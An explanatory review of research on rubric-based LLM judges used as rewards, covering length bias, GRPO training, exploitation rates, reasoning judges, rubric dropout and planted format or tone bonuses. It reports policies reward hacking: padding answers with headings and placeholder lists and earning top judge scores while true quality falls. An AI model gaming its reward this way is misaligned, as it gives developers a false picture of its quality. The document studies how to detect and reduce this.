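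The developers first looked at their system's scores by answer length on the benchmark's 525 cases. Answers under 2,000 characters averaged 0.47, those between 2,000 and 3,000 averaged 0.68, and those between 4,000 and 5,000 averaged 0.71. The relationship is far from linear, although the short answers may have come from different kinds of question. The developers told the system to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters, cutting filler but keeping doses, thresholds and warning signs.

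The average answer shrank from 4,383 to 2,789 characters, and the score given by GPT-5.4 rose from 0.617 to 0.627. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the score fell from 0.677 to 0.659 according to the paper's table of versions, though a footnote reports the same two figures as an increase. Both changes are smaller than the standard error of about 0.02.

The paper attributes the gain under GPT-5.4 to a smaller length penalty, which implies that the reported scores include the penalty. If so, the raw score must have fallen from about 0.687 to 0.650, and the smaller penalty turned that loss into a small gain. But the scoring formula in the paper has no length term. If the reported scores are raw, shortening the answers did no measurable harm, and applying the penalty would increase the gain by 4.7 points.

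A length penalty ought to encourage removing filler while keeping the doses, and many clinicians would prefer the shorter answer, so writing to a target isn't necessarily cheating. The method is weaker in that Cruz and Rey-Blanco chose the target from scores on the same 525 cases they used to report the result, so it may suit the benchmark better than it suits new patients.

### Estimating the judge's share of the effect

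None of these corrections separates a judge that misreads long answers from a rubric that pays for more text. A statistical model of the judge's errors could do so if experts had graded the same criteria. Let $s_i$ be the judge's verdict on criterion $i$, $e_i$ the experts' verdict, $\ell$ the answer's length and $f$ a measure of its formatting, such as the number of headings. One could then fit

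$$\log\frac{P(s_i = 1)}{P(s_i = 0)} = \alpha + \delta e_i + \lambda \ell + \kappa f$$

The coefficient $\delta$ measures how closely the judge follows the experts. If $\lambda$ is positive, the judge is more likely to pass a criterion in a longer answer even when the experts' verdict is the same. If $\lambda$ is near zero but total scores still rise with length, the extra points mostly come from criteria that the answers met. The coefficient $\kappa$ measures the same effect for formatting, which the HealthBench correction accounts for only by counting the characters it adds.

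Zhao and colleagues have collected data that would allow a small version of this analysis. Three physicians graded 1,296 criteria in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answers, and the judge agreed closely with their majority vote (macro-F1 of 0.930). The judge is therefore unlikely to have made large numbers of errors, but the study reports agreement by stage of clinical reasoning, not by length. The physicians graded only the answers to real-world scenarios, so their check doesn't cover the standardised ones.

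Even a positive $\lambda$ might reflect the extra near misses in long answers rather than a bias toward length. Physicians can also overlook errors in long answers, which would hide some of the judge's mistakes. Having both the judge and the physicians grade padded copies of the answers would help separate these explanations.

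## What happens when models are trained against these judges

When developers use a judge to compare finished models, a small bias shifts some scores slightly. In training, the scores determine how the model changes, and the changed model then writes new answers for the same judge. A habit that raises the score slightly each time can spread until it appears in nearly every answer.

Most of the studies below train models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which repeats four steps:

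1. The policy, which is the model being trained, writes several answers to one prompt. Mahmoud and colleagues used 16.
2. The judge grades every answer, and a program turns the verdicts into a score $R_i$ for each.
3. The program subtracts the group's mean score $\mu$ and divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$, which gives each answer an advantage, $\hat{A}_i = (R_i - \mu)/\sigma$.
4. The algorithm adjusts the policy to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

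Dividing by the standard deviation can make a tiny bias count as much as a large one. Suppose 16 answers to the haemophilia question give identical advice, but half have bold headings and the judge wrongly scores those 0.01 higher. Eight answers score 0.60 and eight score 0.61, so their advantages are −1 and +1. A bias of 0.10 would have produced the same advantages.

Usually the answers also differ in content. If that raises the standard deviation to 0.10, the headings add only about 0.1 to an answer's advantage. But if headings are unrelated to quality, the differences in content will favour answers with headings on some prompts and answers without them on others. Over thousands of prompts those effects roughly cancel out, while the bias always favours headings.

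### How much of the new credit is false

Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same small model with two different judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B. After every 25 training steps, they tested it on 300 prompts per subject and had their panel of three stronger judges regrade the answers. Their exploitation rate is the share of newly credited criteria, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

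$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,n_i\,r_i}{\sum_i w_i\,n_i}$$

The sums cover every criterion for every test prompt. Here $n_i$ is 1 if the training judge credits criterion $i$ now but did not at the previous test, and $r_i$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. If the judge newly credits criteria worth 10, 5 and 5 points, and the panel rejects only the 10-point one, the rate is 50%.

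The table also shows how much longer the answers became and the change in their overall quality, which a judge rated from 1 to 7 without a rubric.

| Training judge | Subject | Exploitation rate | Growth in length | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 4.1× | −2.26 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | rose from 63% to 75% | 2.4× | −1.65 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | stayed at 15–21% | 2.8× | −0.95 |
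| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | stayed at 19–28% | 1.6× | −0.31 |

These rates are much higher than the judges' overall rates of false credit because they count only new credit. A judge that makes random errors will always give some false new credit, and those errors make up a larger share of new credit as real improvement slows. Part of the rise under GPT-4o-mini could therefore reflect slower progress rather than more exploitation.

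The scores are stronger evidence, because those from GPT-4o-mini kept rising after the panel's had levelled off. On HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader, the medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316. Using a larger policy didn't solve the problem. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, models of 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% in medicine and rose by about 25 points.

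These results suggest that a more accurate judge leaves fewer errors for the trained model to exploit. Of the two judges, only GPT-OSS-120B reasons before it replies. No run compared the same judge with and without reasoning, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from reasoning.

Both judges used the same rubrics, so the judge probably contributed to the greater growth in length under GPT-4o-mini. This could have happened even if GPT-4o-mini had no bias toward length itself, because longer answers contain more statements that almost meet a criterion and that it might wrongly accept.

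A developer who relies only on the training judge would get no warning of this, because that judge's scores were highest at or near the end of every run. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that needs no other judge. They show the policy the rubric, sample ten answers, and measure how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is removed from the prompt. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to write the same answers without the rubric as it would with it. Within each run, this measure closely tracked the panel's score ($r$ = 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of that score's peak.

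### Training with and without a reasoning judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, made a more controlled comparison. They used GPT-OSS-120B as the reference judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its scores, which were on a scale from 0 to 9. The non-reasoning judges learned to predict the score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning and scores, then were trained further with reinforcement learning.

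The researchers used these judges to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps. GPT-OSS-120B then scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

Non-reasoning judges of every size, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, led to reward hacking. Most policies eventually earned the maximum score from the judge that trained them, while their scores from GPT-OSS-120B fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and let those scores peak higher first, but neither larger judges nor a penalty for moving away from the original model prevented it.

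When models were trained against reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, their scores from GPT-OSS-120B kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and much faster after that.

Liu and colleagues tested whether a rubric could replace reasoning. They had GPT-OSS-120B write a rubric for each instruction, then gave these rubrics to a 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge, both when training the judge and when using it to train policies. The table compares this judge with others. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha with GPT-OSS-120B, where 100 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.

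| Judge | Average reasoning (tokens) | Agreement | Policies' scores from GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, no rubric | none | 87.8 | fell after a peak |
| 14B, with rubric | none | 89.7 | fell after a peak |
| 8B, low effort | 43 | 79.9 | fell severely |
| 8B, medium effort | 200 | 86.0 | better than low effort, worse than high |
| 8B, high effort | 982 | 89.3 | kept rising |

The non-reasoning judge with a rubric agreed with GPT-OSS-120B about as closely as the best reasoning judge did, but training against it led to reward hacking. The agreement test used existing answers, whereas training pushes the policy towards answers the judge gets wrong. High agreement with experts or stronger models is therefore only limited evidence that a judge will work well as a reward.

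Having the judge reason did not by itself prevent reward hacking. Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning judges through reinforcement learning alone, without first having them imitate GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning. An 8-billion-parameter judge trained this way had an agreement of 86.0, and the policies trained with it hacked the reward much as they did under the non-reasoning judges.

The successful judges learned from the reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B, the same model that later graded the policies, so they may have learned its blind spots too. Liu and colleagues found that some of the high scores came from answers that misled the judges. The main result therefore shows that reasoning judges helped policies score well with GPT-OSS-120B, but not that the answers were better.

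The rubric experiment also tested only non-reasoning judges, which gave an overall score instead of a verdict on each criterion. It shows that a rubric may not fix the problems of a non-reasoning judge, but not how a reasoning judge with a rubric would compare.

### Changing the criteria at each step

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) changed the reward but kept the same judge. They argue that a fixed rubric gives the policy a stable target, especially when general criteria such as "well-organized" appear in many rubrics. A policy could satisfy "well-organized" each time by opening every answer with a bulleted summary.

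Their method removes a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step. If $m_i$ is 1 for a criterion that remains and 0 for one that doesn't, the reward is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i m_i\,w_i\,s_i}{\sum_i m_i\,w_i}$$

At least three criteria always remain. All the answers to a prompt are scored on the same selection of criteria, so their scores are comparable. A new selection applies at the next step, so the summary might earn points at one step and none at the next.

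Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge during training. To measure quality, they had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade answers to prompts outside the training data, always against the full rubric. Models trained on medical prompts answered questions from HealthBench Hard, and those trained on science prompts answered 368 questions from ResearchQA.

Without dropout, Claude's score for the 8-billion-parameter medical model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score rose to 72%. In science, Claude's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. The table gives Claude's average scores between steps 400 and 600, well after the peak.

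| Model and subject | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout also reduced false credit. In science, removing half the criteria lowered the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini passed and Claude rejected from 37.3% to 29.5% for the largest model. The score on the full training rubric hardly changed, so dropout wasn't simply slowing the model's learning.

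The main benefit was a smaller decline after the peak. The largest science model still lost 16.4 points with half its criteria removed, compared with 21.5 without dropout. The advantage persisted when training continued for two full passes through the data. Each result comes from one run, so the one- or two-point differences in medicine are uncertain, but the science gains are larger and appear at every model size.

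Rubrics often contain near-duplicates, so removing one criterion may leave another that rewards the same habit. Removing similar criteria together improved the scores further. Removing too many criteria didn't help, and in medicine a dropout rate of 60% gave slightly worse results than no dropout.

Yang and colleagues offer a statistical argument for why dropout might work. Suppose two answers each lead their group by about 10 weighted points. One gets its lead from a single 10-point criterion, the other from ten criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both leads average 5 points, but the standard deviation is about 5 for the single-criterion lead and 1.6 for the broader one. The noisier reward should slow learning that depends on a single criterion. The paper presents this as intuition, not a proven mechanism.

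By the same argument, dropout would probably do little to stop a policy from writing longer answers. An answer that earns easy points on many criteria keeps its lead when some of them are dropped. Dropout also doesn't change the balance between criteria that reward content and criteria that penalise excess.

The paper's main comparisons show that, late in training, every answer from the science model trained without dropout reached the length limit, and many consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. Models trained with dropout wrote more varied answers, but the comparisons don't measure dropout's effect on length, so these answers may still have been long.

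A bias against long answers could also explain some of the evidence of reward hacking, because it would lower Claude's scores more as the answers grew. Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in Claude could not make its scores fall while GPT-4o-mini's rose, but they acknowledge that they can't rule out errors that change with the policy. The breakdown by criterion makes a general bias against length less likely to be the full explanation. With half the criteria removed, the largest science model's pass rate rose 14 points on criteria about comparisons, from 41.9% to 55.9%, but only 4 points on criteria about examples.

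### Did the models exploit length, formatting or tone?

None of these three studies isolates length, formatting or tone as the cause. Repeated headings suggest that formatting earned credit, but they appeared alongside other changes. Liu and Wang (2026) report a similar hint about tone in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*. They trained policies with several rubric-based reward models, including some that compare answers in pairs. The most accurate pairwise model produced a policy whose answers said they followed the instructions, but it did worse than the original model on IFEval, which tests checkable instructions. Those statements may have earned reward, but the comparison didn't vary them separately.

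Wang and colleagues came closest to isolating a cause by adding a known preference to a rubric judge. In each run, they trained Qwen3-4B with a bonus of 0.5 for answers that had one particular feature. The format feature was a three-part layout, and the tone feature was a polite or reassuring closing. Other runs rewarded self-praise or particular words.

The table shows the training step at which exploitation began, meaning the bonus had clearly separated the two scores and the feature had become common in top-scoring answers. It also gives each model's final score on a test related to its training. IFBench measures how well a model follows instructions, which the VerInstruct training data was meant to improve.

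| Rewarded feature | VerInstruct: start | IFBench score | HealthBench: start | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.3 | – | 47.4 |
| Format | step 301 | 27.3 | not exploited | – |
| Tone | not exploited | – | step 68 | 43.2 |
| Self-praise | step 478 | 23.7 | step 460 | 36.1 |
| Particular words | step 116 | 27.3 | step 91 | 44.4 |

A judge's preference for a format or tone can therefore be enough to cause reward hacking, but the policy doesn't always learn to exploit it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the unexploited features were too rare in those subjects for the policy to discover them before training ended. Features that appeared more often in good answers at the start of training tended to spread earlier, perhaps because training reinforced them along with the good content.

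The policy's ability to produce a feature also mattered. When asked directly for the three-part layout, Qwen3-4B produced it in only 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for the other features. The layout spread slowly during training, even with bonuses of different sizes. A stronger model might learn it faster.

These experiments show what can happen if a judge has such a preference, but they don't show that ordinary reasoning judges have one. The bonuses were also large. The smallest was 0.3, and an answer counted as successful if its rubric score exceeded 0.5, so the study doesn't test the tiny biases in the example at the start of this section. Polite closings also differ from a confident tone. Self-praise is closer, and the policy took much longer to exploit it.

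Length was not among the features. When *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) removed only the length penalty from its reward, answers grew uncontrollably without a matching gain in accuracy. This shows that the penalty had been limiting length, but not whether answers grew because the judge favoured long ones or because the rubric rewarded their content. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, changing how the verdicts were combined reduced the loss of appropriateness, but changing the judge did not, which suggests that the rubric was the cause in that setting.

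Training against a rubric judge doesn't always make answers longer. In a 50-step run by Rao and Callison-Burch, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the average answer to the validation prompts shrank from 1,097 to 733 tokens, while the number of answers with a perfect rubric score rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. The prompts tested instruction following and had about seven criteria each, so extra material may have earned less reward than it did under the long medical rubrics. The run was also much shorter than the others, and answer length showed no clear trend across the training batches.

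Policies trained with rubrics from *RubricArmor* had higher win rates than those trained with the other methods it compared, even after corrections for length and style. Length is therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement, but this result doesn't show what the policies would have exploited with more training.

A direct test of formatting bias would train two copies of a policy with the same reasoning judge, prompts and rubrics, but remove the markdown from one copy's answers before the judge sees them. The rubrics would have to leave out criteria that require a particular format. If headings and bold text spread only in the copy whose markdown was left in, the judge's response to formatting would be the likely cause. Length would be harder to test this way.
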